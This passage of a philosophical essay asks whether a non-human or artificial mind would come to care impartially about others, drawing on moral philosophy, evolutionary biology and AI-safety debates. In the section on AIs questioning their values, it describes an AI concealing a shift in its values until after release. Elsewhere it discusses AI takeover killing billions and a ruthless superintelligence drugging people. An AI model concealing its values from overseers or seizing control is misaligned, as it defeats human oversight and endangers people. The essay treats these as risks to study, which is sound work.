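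The paperclip maximizer can stop at an even earlier step in the argument. It can agree that what is right for it is right for any similar agent, since it would be glad to have them all making paperclips, and it doesn't neglect the future. But it never treats anyone's good, including its own, as worth adding up.

Sidgwick finds the duty to prefer another's greater good to one's own lesser good as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. This axiom of benevolence could be true, but an agent that ignores it can still plan as well as before, whereas an agent that gets its arithmetic wrong will run out of materials. Yudkowsky draws the same contrast between wrong goals and false beliefs.

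Even Sidgwick conceded that someone could accept the axiom of benevolence and still think it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness, as G. E. Moore reports in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Sidgwick called this conflict between benevolence and self-interest the dualism of practical reason. It kept him from concluding that reason gives only one answer to what we ought to do, as Hauskeller (2015) explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*.

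Sidgwick challenges the egoist using Hume's view that a self is only a series of connected feelings. If Hume is right, the egoist has to explain why one part of the series has more reason to make sacrifices for a later part, such as by saving for retirement, than for a different series. This challenge doesn't apply to the maximizer, because its goal has nothing to do with selves.

### Singer's escalator of reason

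Peter Singer gives a more social account in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), comparing reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. Early humans lived in groups and had to defend their conduct to one another. "Because it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they learned to offer reasons that a disinterested member of the group could accept. Once people reason this way within the group, they can ask why its border should matter, and they find that favoring their own group is no easier to justify than favoring themselves. Singer thinks this reasoning eventually extends their concern beyond tribe and nation, and then beyond their own species to every being with interests.

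The first step in Singer's account depends on having to justify oneself to others. An AI that never has to do so need not take it, and another AI might learn to give acceptable reasons only because they keep people calm. An agent can also take the first step and stop before reaching impartial concern. Villagers who favour their own village can admit that people elsewhere have just as good a reason to favour theirs. Drawing the line at the village may be arbitrary, but it involves no contradiction. Singer's account is more persuasive as a description of how concern spreads among creatures who already owe each other explanations, so it would fit a society of AIs better than a solitary one.

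### Nagel's objective standpoint

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel starts from people's ability to think about themselves from the outside. He examines the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Most people who imagine a stranger hurting them would resent it as well as dislike it, which implies that they think the stranger has a reason to stop. If that reason comes from the pain itself, it doesn't depend on who is feeling it. So when they hurt someone else, they have the same reason to stop.

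Nagel supports this with a claim about how people understand themselves. Anyone can describe the world with themselves in it as just one person among others. Suppose a woman judges that she has a reason to relieve her pain, but withdraws the judgement when she thinks of the same pain only as someone's pain. Nagel thinks she has not fully accepted that she is only one of many equally real people, and he likens this to solipsism, the view that only oneself exists. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he argues that a severe headache seems bad in itself, whoever has it.

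An egoist can adopt this outside view and still decline to help. The egoist can accept that each person has a reason to relieve their own pain. This principle applies equally to everyone, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to relieve another person's pain. Nagel later accepted that some reasons, such as those based on a private ambition, belong only to the person who has them, but he still denied that this is true of reasons to relieve pain. He also conceded that it is hard to argue for objective values except by answering the arguments against them.

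Nagel's argument stops applying to the maximizer at the step about resentment. If saboteurs wreck its factory, the maximizer expects fewer paperclips and tries to stop them, but it need not think that they had any reason to hold back. It can also consider the world from outside, as containing one agent that makes paperclips and many that don't, without wanting anything new. Soares gives a broader form of this reply by denying that any scoring rule exists apart from every point of view. Nagel could answer that a creature that has felt severe pain knows directly that such pain is bad, but an AI may never have felt any.

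### Korsgaard on valuing one's own agency

Christine Korsgaard tries to derive moral obligation from what it takes to act for a reason at all, without appealing to the point of view of the universe. Her Kantian approach is a form of constructivism, the view that moral truths arise from the standpoint of agents and do not exist independently of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* notes that philosophers regard this approach as the most ambitious form of constructivism, because it makes moral obligations binding on all rational beings.

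Korsgaard made the argument in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures from 1992 now online at The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). A simple animal's desires move it directly, but a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, the person needs a principle. A free will can't accept one from outside, so it has to give itself a law. Korsgaard calls this requirement the categorical imperative.

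Kant did not distinguish the categorical imperative from the moral law, but Korsgaard does, because a law can be general without covering everyone. Someone whose law is to act on the desire of the moment behaves like what she calls a wanton. Someone whose law covers the interests of their whole life is an egoist. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law. Korsgaard says that her argument so far does not establish the moral law and that "we need another step".

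That step relies on what Korsgaard calls practical identity, a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. Someone may be a parent, a citizen and a member of a faith, and each identity gives them reasons to act. Korsgaard argues that people can give up particular identities but must have at least one, since otherwise they would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. They need one because they are reflective creatures who must choose their ends. Anyone who acts for reasons must therefore value their own reflective nature, which Korsgaard, following Kant, calls their humanity.

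Korsgaard still has to show that valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing other people's. She argues that reasons are public, much as Wittgenstein argued that no language could be private to one speaker. In her view, a listener cannot hear "stop, you're hurting me" as mere noise, because understanding it already means treating the speaker as a person who can give the listener reasons.

An alien optimizer could reject Korsgaard's argument at several points. It might reflect only on its methods and never on its final goal. Korsgaard could say that it is then not an agent in her sense, but that would not make it worse at engineering. If it did reflect on its goal, it could think of itself as the steward of the paperclips, as her egoist is the steward of his own interests. It would then value its power to choose ends only for what that power produced, and would give it up for a fixed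 routine that made more paperclips. It could also understand a person's protest as information about what that person will do next, the way a poker player reads an opponent's sigh. Many of Korsgaard's critics think that the move to public reasons fails even for humans.

### A consistent Caligula

Sharon Street, another constructivist, thinks that no argument of this kind can succeed. Her example, from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing children and whose other beliefs and values all fit with this one. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog summary of Street's article of that name, sets out three views of him. Kantians think no such agent could exist. Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that are independent of anyone's attitudes, think he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values. Street takes the Humean view that there are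 no values all agents must share. On this view, an agent has a reason to do something if it judges that it does and this judgement holds up when checked against its other judgements about reasons. Caligula's judgement holds up, so on this view he has a reason to torture children.

Street offers four replies to people who find this repugnant. First, actual humans are unlikely to be so coherent. Second, Caligula's reasons might seem less bizarre if we could imagine his mind in full detail. Third, his having a reason doesn't give us one, so we can still condemn him. Fourth, we would be within our rights to stop him. The first reply is less comforting when applied to machines, because an artificial mind with a single goal might come much closer to ideal coherence than humans, whose motives are probably too tangled to reach it.

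Street stipulates that Caligula is coherent, so the example doesn't prove that such a mind is possible. A Kantian can say that the description hides a contradiction, as "the largest prime number" does. But the Kantian then has to find the contradiction, and Korsgaard's attempt leaves too many ways to avoid its conclusion. If there is no contradiction, a mind can be consistent, clever and entirely without concern for others. Realists and Humeans would still disagree about whether that mind was making a mistake, but they could agree on what it would do.

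### Whether evolution leaves benevolence standing

Another defence of impartial concern is based on where moral beliefs come from. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, people lack good grounds for a belief if natural selection gave it to them for reasons unconnected with its truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has any reason to hold it. Street argues that if moral truths were independent of us, natural selection would have been very unlikely to lead us to them.

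In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) use evolutionary debunking arguments selectively to break Sidgwick's deadlock between egoism and benevolence. Evolution easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives. It has much more trouble explaining why anyone would believe that a stranger's good matters as much as their own, because acting on that belief would tend to reduce the number of one's descendants. They conclude that the belief in universal benevolence came from the general capacity to reason, which selection favoured because it was useful in other ways, and which also allows people to grasp moral truths. The evolutionary explanation therefore undermines the support for egoism but not for benevolence. In their view, Darwin's remark about the morals of hive-bees threatens particular moral rules but not a principle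 this abstract.

If they are right, minds with any history should be able to reach the principle. Roger Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article that reuses their title, notes that they expect rational beings to converge on the principle, other things being equal. They cite leading thinkers from the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions as signs of this convergence. Crisp objects that much of what those traditions teach about helping others rests on social roles or reciprocity, which is far from utilitarian impartiality. An egoist could also quote these thinkers in favour of self-love. All of them were human, so their agreement is not independent evidence of convergence, and agreement from AIs that learned from their books would not be either.

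Crisp also thinks that egoism withstands evolutionary debunking about as well as benevolence does. We would expect natural selection to produce creatures that care for themselves and their kin, but a pure egoist cares only for themselves, not their kin. Guy Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, makes the same point and adds that pure egoism would have been a poor strategy in the small, close communities of our ancestors. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is open to debunking too.

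In his main objection, Kahane grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer everything they say about evolution. They admit that universal benevolence is "empty of content" until someone adds an account of what is good for individuals. The obvious thing to add is that suffering is bad, but hardly any belief has a plainer evolutionary explanation. Kahane quotes Street's observation that a creature that enjoyed the sensation of its bones breaking would have left very few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. A utilitarian might reply that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad, but defenders of partiality can say the same about their own view.

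Some accounts of the good life would survive even a thorough evolutionary debunking. Kahane suggests ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths, or celibate communion with God, since natural selection probably wouldn't have favoured either. A utilitarian who accepted one of these accounts might count everyone equally and see nothing bad in agony. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that if debunking threatens every theory of well-being, it gives no reason to prefer one over another. Kahane compares this reply to a dispute among cult members about what makes their leader great. Once they learn that someone brainwashed them into thinking he was great, they shouldn't resume the dispute.

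One way out is to give up moral realism, since debunking arguments then lose their force. But they then no longer undermine partiality either, and it is much harder to argue that an agent with no concern for others has any reason to acquire some. Kahane suspects that many people would still choose to keep the belief that pain is bad and give up strict impartiality.

His dilemma seems to refute the claim that evolution favours benevolence over partiality, though it does not show that benevolence is false. It is a particular problem for anyone who hopes to persuade an alien in this way, because humans who accept the bare principle can fill it in with what they already believe about pain, but an alien might have no such beliefs.

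Crisp has since moved closer to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, partly because of another thought experiment. Visitors to one planet meet rational beings who sacrifice value for no reason. On a second planet they meet wholly unselfish beings, who give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves or to someone else. Crisp finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the wasteful beings than that of the unselfish ones. He also now takes more seriously the Buddhist idea that there is no lasting self, which would make egoism hard even to state.

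These arguments give better reasons to doubt egoism than to expect kindness from machines. A paperclip maximizer wastes nothing by its own standard, and it doesn't need to believe in a lasting self. Crisp also thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement when equally competent people disagree with them, so impartiality is far from being something every rational mind must accept.

### When an AI asks where its values came from

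If people deliberately gave an AI impartial concern, debunking arguments could undermine that too. Dale and Saad point out that a system trained to take such arguments seriously might apply them to its own training. It would know that humans had helped to choose its values, and that they often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth. They compare it to a child with a strict religious upbringing who hides her first doubts until she can explore them freely. An AI might hide a change of values until after its release.

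Such reflection could widen an AI's concern. The AI might decide that the human preference for humans is left over from tribal instinct and start to give weight to animals and digital minds. It might then go too far and reject the importance of friends and family because that also has tribal roots. A bad argument could change its values as much as a good one if the AI found it convincing. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by withholding the relevant facts, because a capable system would probably work them out.

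They recommend building AIs that err on the side of changing their values too little. One proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. Their toy version has three copies of the language model GPT-4, one a utilitarian, one a believer in moral duties and one a defender of common sense. The researchers would show them invented evidence that believing premature death is bad has no connection with moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. This is only a proposal, so it provides no evidence of how models would vote.

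How much a debunking argument weakens an AI's concern for people may depend on whether that concern is based on a moral belief. An AI that helps people because it believes morality requires it could stop when it loses that belief, but one that simply wants them to do well may have no such belief to lose. Parents who learn about the hormones behind their affection don't usually stop loving their children, and a paperclip maximizer that learned how it came to want paperclips could likewise go on wanting them.

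### Two impartial minds on one moon

Even if one of the arguments for impartiality succeeded, a mind that accepted it would still have to decide who counts and what is good for them. Sidgwick treats these as separate questions. He sides with Bentham and Mill in counting every being capable of pleasure and pain. He then argues at length that happiness is the only ultimate good, and notes that his axiom leads to utilitarianism only for those who agree.

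Suppose two impartial AIs look after a small moon. Neither favours itself or its makers. The Hedonist counts every being that can feel, and measures benefit by how pleasant its experiences are. The Planner counts every being that pursues long-term plans, and measures benefit by whether the plans succeed. The moon has a thousand human settlers and a billion burrowing animals, which feel the cold but don't make plans. It also has a vast fungus that feels nothing but has spent centuries growing towards a design of its own.

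The Hedonist would open a heat vent that would warm the burrows and kill the fungus, while the Planner would keep it shut. One settler wants to finish mapping the ice caves, although the work causes her constant pain. The Hedonist would secretly drug her water so that she spent her remaining years content in bed, while the Planner would keep her alert and able to work. If the settlers wanted to flatten the burrows to build a monument, the Planner would lend them a digger and the Hedonist would stop them. Both AIs would pull a settler out of a crevasse, at least if she was enjoying life and had something left to do.

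Neither AI has violated the axiom of impartiality, and they may agree about every physical fact on the moon. The settlers might reasonably prefer an AI that was biased towards humans and shared their idea of a good life. The arguments for impartiality also don't all support the same standard of benefit. Nagel begins from the badness of pain, which favours the Hedonist, while Korsgaard begins from the capacity to choose ends, which is closer to the Planner, although she also argues that people have obligations to other living things.

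### Accepting a reason and acting on it

An AI with alien values might accept an argument for impartiality, along with a humane account of who counts and what is good for them, and still not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge that they ought to do something and have no motive to do it. If this is possible, the AI could agree that it ought to spare humanity and still not do so. If it is not possible, an AI with no such motive has not really made the judgement, even if it can recite the argument, and humanity is no safer.

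Judgement and motive can diverge in humans too. Korsgaard describes a lawyer whose client has left a fortune to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that gives everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books, and she is tempted to suppress it. Having studied Hume, she thinks she disapproves of injustice only because unjust acts usually do harm, and this one would do good. Destroying the will might still fill her with self-hatred, and the feeling might even stop her, but she no longer thinks it gives her a reason. Her motive lacks a supporting judgement, whereas an AI could judge that it has a reason to act and not be motivated to do so.

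A defender of these arguments can define a rational agent as one that does what it judges it has most reason to do. An agent that accepted impartiality but ignored it would then be irrational by definition, though, as Bostrom observed, it could still be an excellent planner.

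## What evolution can show from one kind species

Reason alone may not make a mind care about others. Humans do care, so something in their history must have produced that concern, and a mind with a different history might lack it. Biologists can explain a good deal about how concern for others evolves, but they know of only one species whose members sometimes extend it to beings of every kind.

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. He thought these consciences could approve of different things. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.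 He thought these people would still have a sense of right and wrong, because they would feel miserable when they remembered following a brief instinct over a lasting one.

Sidgwick answered that a superior bee would surely want a milder solution to its population problem. Darwin doubted it, because human societies had often solved the same problem by killing infant girls. Darwin's prediction covers only animals with social instincts, so it gives no reason to expect a conscience in a clever creature without them.

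### Helping relatives and partners

In the 1960s, the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour helping relatives, even when the helper leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour who doesn't help. Relatives share genes, so when a gene makes its carrier help a relative, that relative may carry a copy of the same gene and pass it on. According to Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the share of genes they have in common by recent descent.

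Suppose that helping leaves the giver with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. Full siblings have a relatedness (r) of 1/2, so r times the benefit (b) is 1.5. That is more than the one offspring lost, so a gene for helping spreads. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so rb is 0.375, and the gene dies out unless the help gives the cousin more than eight extra offspring. For a stranger r is zero, so the gene dies out however large the benefit is.

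Unrelated animals can gain by trading favours. If an animal gives up c to help now and its partner will return a benefit b with probability w, the helper gains on average when wb > c. If c is one and b is three, the partner has to return the favour more than a third of the time. Gossip extends this in humans, because people who hear about a kind act may reward it even if the recipient can't. But w falls to zero when the recipient is powerless, nobody else is watching and the two will never meet again.

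Both rules explain why a tendency spreads, not what the animal wants. A mother's love for her child is a final goal, not a means of spreading her genes, and it would continue even if the child could never help her in return. Feelings are also imprecise. An ancestor who pitied whoever was crying nearby would usually have been pitying a relative or an ally, so the tendency could spread even if the pity sometimes went to a stranger. Vlerick (2020), in *Explaining human altruism*, calls it puzzling from an evolutionary perspective that people often help strangers who cannot return the favour. Imprecise feelings may partly explain this, but neither rule predicts how imprecise they will be in a given species.

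### Generosity within the group and war outside it

Another explanation relies on competition between groups. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated early human foragers who differed in two inherited traits. Each person was either an altruist, who helped the group at a loss to themselves, or a non-altruist. Each was also either tolerant of other groups or parochial, meaning hostile to them. Only parochial altruists fought, since parochial non-altruists would not risk their lives for the group.

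The simulation had 20 groups, each with 26 people of the same generation. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shared equally. The altruist's own share was 0.02/26, or less than 0.001, so each contribution left the altruist worse off. When two groups were at peace, their tolerant members gained from dealing with one another, while parochial members got none of those gains. Selection within each group therefore worked against both altruism and parochialism.

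War could reverse this. Groups were more likely to have hostile meetings when either had many parochial members. The program's outline, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, gives the probability that a hostile meeting became a war as D, the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. The side with more fighters won with probability ½ + ½D, and otherwise the war was a draw. If parochial altruists made up half of one group and 30% of the other, D would be 0.2, so one hostile meeting in five would become a war, and the stronger side would win 60% of those wars. Each war killed 14% of the fighters on both sides. If one side won at this value of D, half of the losing group's survivors would also die, and the winners' offspring would replace them.

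In the simulation, altruism and parochialism could survive together but not alone. The population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 15% of people were altruists and about 15% were parochial. In the warlike one, both figures were around 85%, and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. War killed 3.6% of the warlike population each generation, less than a third of what archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for real foragers. A peaceful population could turn warlike in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruism rarer by making the groups more alike.

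The type closest to a cosmopolitan is the tolerant altruist, whom Choi and Bowles would expect to give to both insiders and outsiders. Tolerant altruists were rare in both conditions. The simulation explains how a species could become generous to insiders and dangerous to outsiders, and an alien species with that history might treat other species badly. But it shows only that humans could have evolved this way, and Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist.

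The model does fit an experiment in Papua New Guinea, where people favoured their own language group when giving and punished outsiders more harshly for being ungenerous to a member of that group. Kin selection can't explain the giving, because the giver lost exactly what the recipient gained. It favours giving only when the recipient's gain, multiplied by the relatedness of the two people, exceeds the giver's loss. That can't happen when the gain and loss are equal, even between identical twins, whose relatedness is 1.

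### What culture may have added

Choi and Bowles note that teaching and upbringing can redirect or even override human parochialism. Darwin also gave culture a large part. He thought that sympathy at first extended only to the tribe. As tribes merged into nations, the simplest reasoning would lead people to extend it to fellow citizens they had never met, and after that only an artificial barrier kept it from reaching all nations and races. He thought concern for animals came later still, and spread to the young through instruction and example once a few people practised and honoured it. He doubted that the social instincts would ever have led anyone to love an enemy without the help of reason, teaching and the love or fear of God. Much of his evidence about other societies came from travellers, whose prejudices he often repeated, so it only weakly supports this order of stages.

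Yudkowsky and Soares make culture's contribution sound more like luck. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of their online supplement, they argue that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, helped end most slavery. That belief may have spread because Christians felt obliged to convert distant strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think people could have reached universalism without such specific religious beliefs, but they don't think history happened that way.

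The idea itself has arisen more than once, however. Roman Stoics counted every human being as a fellow citizen without drawing on Christianity. The Stoics did not abolish slavery, so Yudkowsky and Soares may still be right about what it took for people to act on the idea. Human brains can apparently reach universalism from several starting points, but all these cultures belonged to one species, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of brains.

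### Soares on how kindness could have failed to appear

In his 2022 essay on aliens, Soares attributes humans' wide circle of concern to a combination of three factors. Our ancestors' success depended on more people than their close relatives. They couldn't work out exactly how much each act of kindness would benefit them, so they relied on general feelings. Natural selection then had too little time to narrow those feelings.

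*Human Values Are Contingent* imagines aliens that became good at mathematics before they began living in large groups. Such an alien might sense that it shares 50% of its ancestry with one individual and 12.5% with another, and care about each accordingly. It would in effect be applying Hamilton's rule directly, and would not care about strangers. Aliens as closely related to one another as ants in a colony might not need a general sense of friendship either. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked if only about 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, though they do not derive this figure from anything.

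Soares gives a fuller argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), which answers people who hope that training AIs among other agents will make them kind. Some evidence supports that hope, since sociopaths have not taken over the human population, apparently because other people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care. But Soares thinks kindness was useful to our ancestors mainly because it won them allies and trust, which an agent could also get by building a long record of honesty, making its thinking easy to inspect, or merging completely with its allies. A machine might be able to do the last two, which humans can do very little. This is a good reason not to treat kindness as inevitable, but it doesn't show how often a mind would take one of the other routes.

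Even minds that adopted some of their partners' goals could differ in how much weight they gave those goals, how long they stayed patient and which kinds of cheating they resented. Soares expects a mind very unlike ours to handle these details very differently. For example, power corrupts humans, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard against.

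Empathy may also depend on details of how the human brain works. People wince when they see a rock fall on someone else's toe. One explanation is that they predict other people with the same mental machinery they use for themselves, which works because human brains are so alike. An AI has no human body, and its own mind may be a poor guide to ours. Soares considers this account of empathy plausible and uses it to illustrate how much can depend on such details.

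Researchers disagree about where empathy comes from. In a passage quoted in *Against empathy-by-default*, Beren Millidge argues that feeling other people's emotions as one's own arises naturally from how mammals' minds work, and that evolution didn't have to add it for its social benefits. If so, it might also appear in AIs that learn in a similar way. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, disagrees. One of his examples is that people can have different opinions of tofu and feta, which can look alike. If the brain can learn to treat those differently, it can presumably also learn to distinguish another person's pain from its own.

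Soares's last worry is that an AI might reason its kindness away. It might care only about a smiling person in front of its camera and not about people far away. When it noticed the inconsistency, it could either extend its concern to everyone or drop it. He compares this with a person who enjoys sneering at opponents and has a slight doubt about it, but eventually stops, even though the pleasure was stronger than the doubt. This person ends up kinder, though, so the example equally supports the hope that a little kindness could grow.

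In a later debate between Soares and Christiano, one participant argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own development away from results it found horrifying. Another doubted that the AI would experience such a change in itself as a loss. Most people today don't think they have betrayed the sky gods their ancestors cared about, because they no longer believe in those gods. A superintelligence might come to regard "what this creature wants" as a similarly confused idea. Christiano doubts that people, at least, would abandon nearly all their kindness to existing beings if they had longer to think.

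### Christiano's argument from the one known case

Christiano starts from something much weaker than full cosmopolitan concern. He defines kindness as the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping whatever weak beings happen to exist get what they want. Soares thinks the word "kindness" has too many other connotations, so he calls this "pseudokindness". He also objects that the definition doesn't specify how the helper interprets those wants. Christiano believes that people collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to kindness. With world output at roughly $100 trillion a year, a millionth would be $100 million. He takes Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth, which would be $100. Since the only intelligent species anyone has observed devotes more than a millionth, he finds it striking to be confident that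 AIs will have a million times less kindness.

An obvious objection is that humans have picked out one of their own quirks after the fact and assumed that it is common. Christiano thinks this would be a fair criticism of someone who argued that AIs will like art because humans do. But any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will kill it, whatever the species is like.

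He also thinks that messy minds are more likely to contain a little kindness. Suppose a mind has 1,000 separate drives and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being kind. If the drives are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the drives are instead either all kind or all unkind, the chance is one in 1,000. Using a tiny share of resources to help others would barely affect survival, so selection would have little power to remove this kindness.

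Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. If most people are like him, the one species known to be kind may not have the trait Christiano has in mind.

### Ten causes or one

Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents that he thinks contributed to human kindness. In Christiano's summary, people needed to trade favours, weren't smart enough to keep explicit track of favours and kinship, tended to live near their allies, and used empathy to understand one another. They also acquired religions and a belief in moral truth, and didn't evolve much further after they became clever. Yudkowsky concludes that other minds are unlikely to become kind. As Christiano understands him, he gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being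 nice and AIs almost none. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion, because if ten different things each make a species somewhat kinder, most species will probably have a few of them.

A toy calculation, in which each species' kindness is scored from 0 to 10, shows when this is right. If kindness has a single cause, worth ten points and present in half of all species, the average score is 5, but half of the species have no kindness at all. If it has ten causes, each worth one point and present in half of all species, the average is still 5. But if those causes are independent, only one species in 1,024 lacks all of them, and 89% of species score between 3 and 7. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from the average, drops from 5 to about 1.6.

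Someone explaining human kindness will naturally list the causes that humans have, so it is no coincidence that humans have all ten. Suppose that there are twenty possible causes, that every species has an even chance of having each one, and that humans have ten. Another species would have, on average, five of the human causes and five that humans lack. It would be about as kind as humans are, for partly different reasons.

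The result depends on how the causes work:

| Causes of kindness | Average score | Standard deviation | Species or minds with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large cause, present in half | 5 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Ten small independent causes, each present in half | 5 | 1.6 | 0.1% |
| Ten small causes that share a condition | 5 | 4.1 | 17% |
| Ten small independent causes, each present in one in 20 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60% |
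| Ten causes, each present in half, that work only together | 0.01 | 0.3 | 99.9% |

To see the effect of a shared condition, suppose that half of all species are social, and that a social species has a 90% chance of having each cause while any other species has a 10% chance. The spread is then nearly as wide as with one large cause. This worry is realistic because several items on Yudkowsky's list depend on living in groups and several on being bad at calculation. A species that differed from humans in either respect could lose many of the causes at once.

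Christiano's conclusion also requires average kindness to be similar across the minds he compares. Having many small causes narrows the spread around the average, but we can't infer the average from that. If each cause is present in only one mind in 20, most minds have no kindness and nearly all the rest have very little. The human case is a reasonable guide to social animals on other planets, but a doubtful one to AIs. AIs could be less kind than the human case suggests, but they could also be kinder, because, as Christiano points out, developers reward them for treating people well and train them on the writing of a fairly kind species.

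Yudkowsky's pessimism would make most sense if the causes had to work together. Christiano sees no sign of this in the list, where each item looks to him like a separate contribution. Neither has data on a second species that could show whether the causes contribute separately or work only in combination.

### Where the two sides agree

Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat death as nearly certain. He thinks their arguments could lower the chance that an AI has some kindness to around 50%, or somewhat less, but not to almost zero.

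Christiano also finds one of their arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were still fairly unintelligent, and it might eventually have removed kindness if it had kept shaping them afterwards. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He thinks this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, but he agrees that an AI will eventually stop being kind if its training includes enough cases where kindness is a disadvantage.

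The debate moved Soares a little in the other direction, making him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself. He allowed that the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in 1,000.

### Byrnes on indifference

Byrnes approaches the question through the design of learning systems. Some readers point out that people have often ignored suffering right in front of them. He agrees, but says this needs no special explanation because indifference is the default. He doesn't care about countless facts, such as whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. He is surprised instead that people care about one another at all.

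He explains it with a set of inborn drives. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that follows rules specified by genes. He places the social instincts in the second part and traces compassion, friendship, the sense of justice and spite to them. His essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* attributes people's belief that kindness is natural to what he calls Approval Reward, an inborn drive that makes other people's approval rewarding. If that is right, our sense that any intelligent being would be kind is better evidence about humans than about other minds.

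Byrnes applies this to machines in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He expects a powerful system that learns mainly from rewards to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it, and he says nobody yet knows how. Such a system might forcibly drug a person if its goal were to make them happy. He makes an exception for language models to the extent that they imitate people, who mostly aren't ruthless.

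Even if Byrnes is right that every learner begins indifferent, Christiano may still be right that the causes of kindness are common. People have almost no reason to care about the number of leaves on a tree, but a mind that lives among other minds has to predict them, deal with them and often please them, so it has many more opportunities to start caring about them. It also has more opportunities to start hating them because, according to Byrnes, spite comes from the same drives as compassion.

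### How much one case can support

How far the human example should change someone's mind depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a person initially thinks every frequency of kindness among intelligent species, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. After seeing one kind species, they should put the chance that the next is kind at (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two in three, by the rule of succession. Now take a sceptic who initially expects only 1% of species to be kind, and is as sure of this as if they had already seen 98 unkind species and no kind ones. After seeing humans, the sceptic should raise the estimate to 2/101, or about 2%. Nobody has seen 98 unkind species, so arguments like those of Soares have to justify the sceptic's starting point.

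If only kind species asked this question, every species that asked it would find itself kind, however rare kindness was, and the human example would count for even less. Christiano's version largely avoids this problem, because an unkind species would also want to know whether its AI would kill it. Humans are therefore some evidence that kindness isn't extremely rare. If only one intelligent species in a trillion cared about the weak, it would be an enormous coincidence that the first one we know of does. Humans also prove that evolution can produce such concern.

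Humans have empathy, gossip, religion and a limited ability to track kinship, and nobody can tell from humans alone which of these their kindness required. Other animals provide a little more evidence. Darwin reported that Indian crows fed their blind companions, that a dog licked a sick cat whenever it passed her basket, and that a small monkey attacked a fierce baboon to save its keeper. If these reports are accurate, sympathy can extend to other species without religion or language. But the animals were mostly helping companions they knew, which is still far from caring about every mind. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that primates would reliably become kind if they evolved again.

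Discovering ten more kind species would greatly improve the estimate for evolved minds. It would help much less with AIs, because none of those species would have got its values from training.

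## Fair treatment that rests on bargaining

An AI with nothing like human kindness might still treat other minds fairly if fairness got it more of what it wanted. A paperclip maximizer that needed iron could pay the owners of a mine a good price without wishing them well. Ordinary trade gives it no reason to keep paying once the mine is empty, but some writers think similar reasoning could protect partners who are weak, simulated, or too far away for any signal to reach them.

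### Gauthier and the useful partner

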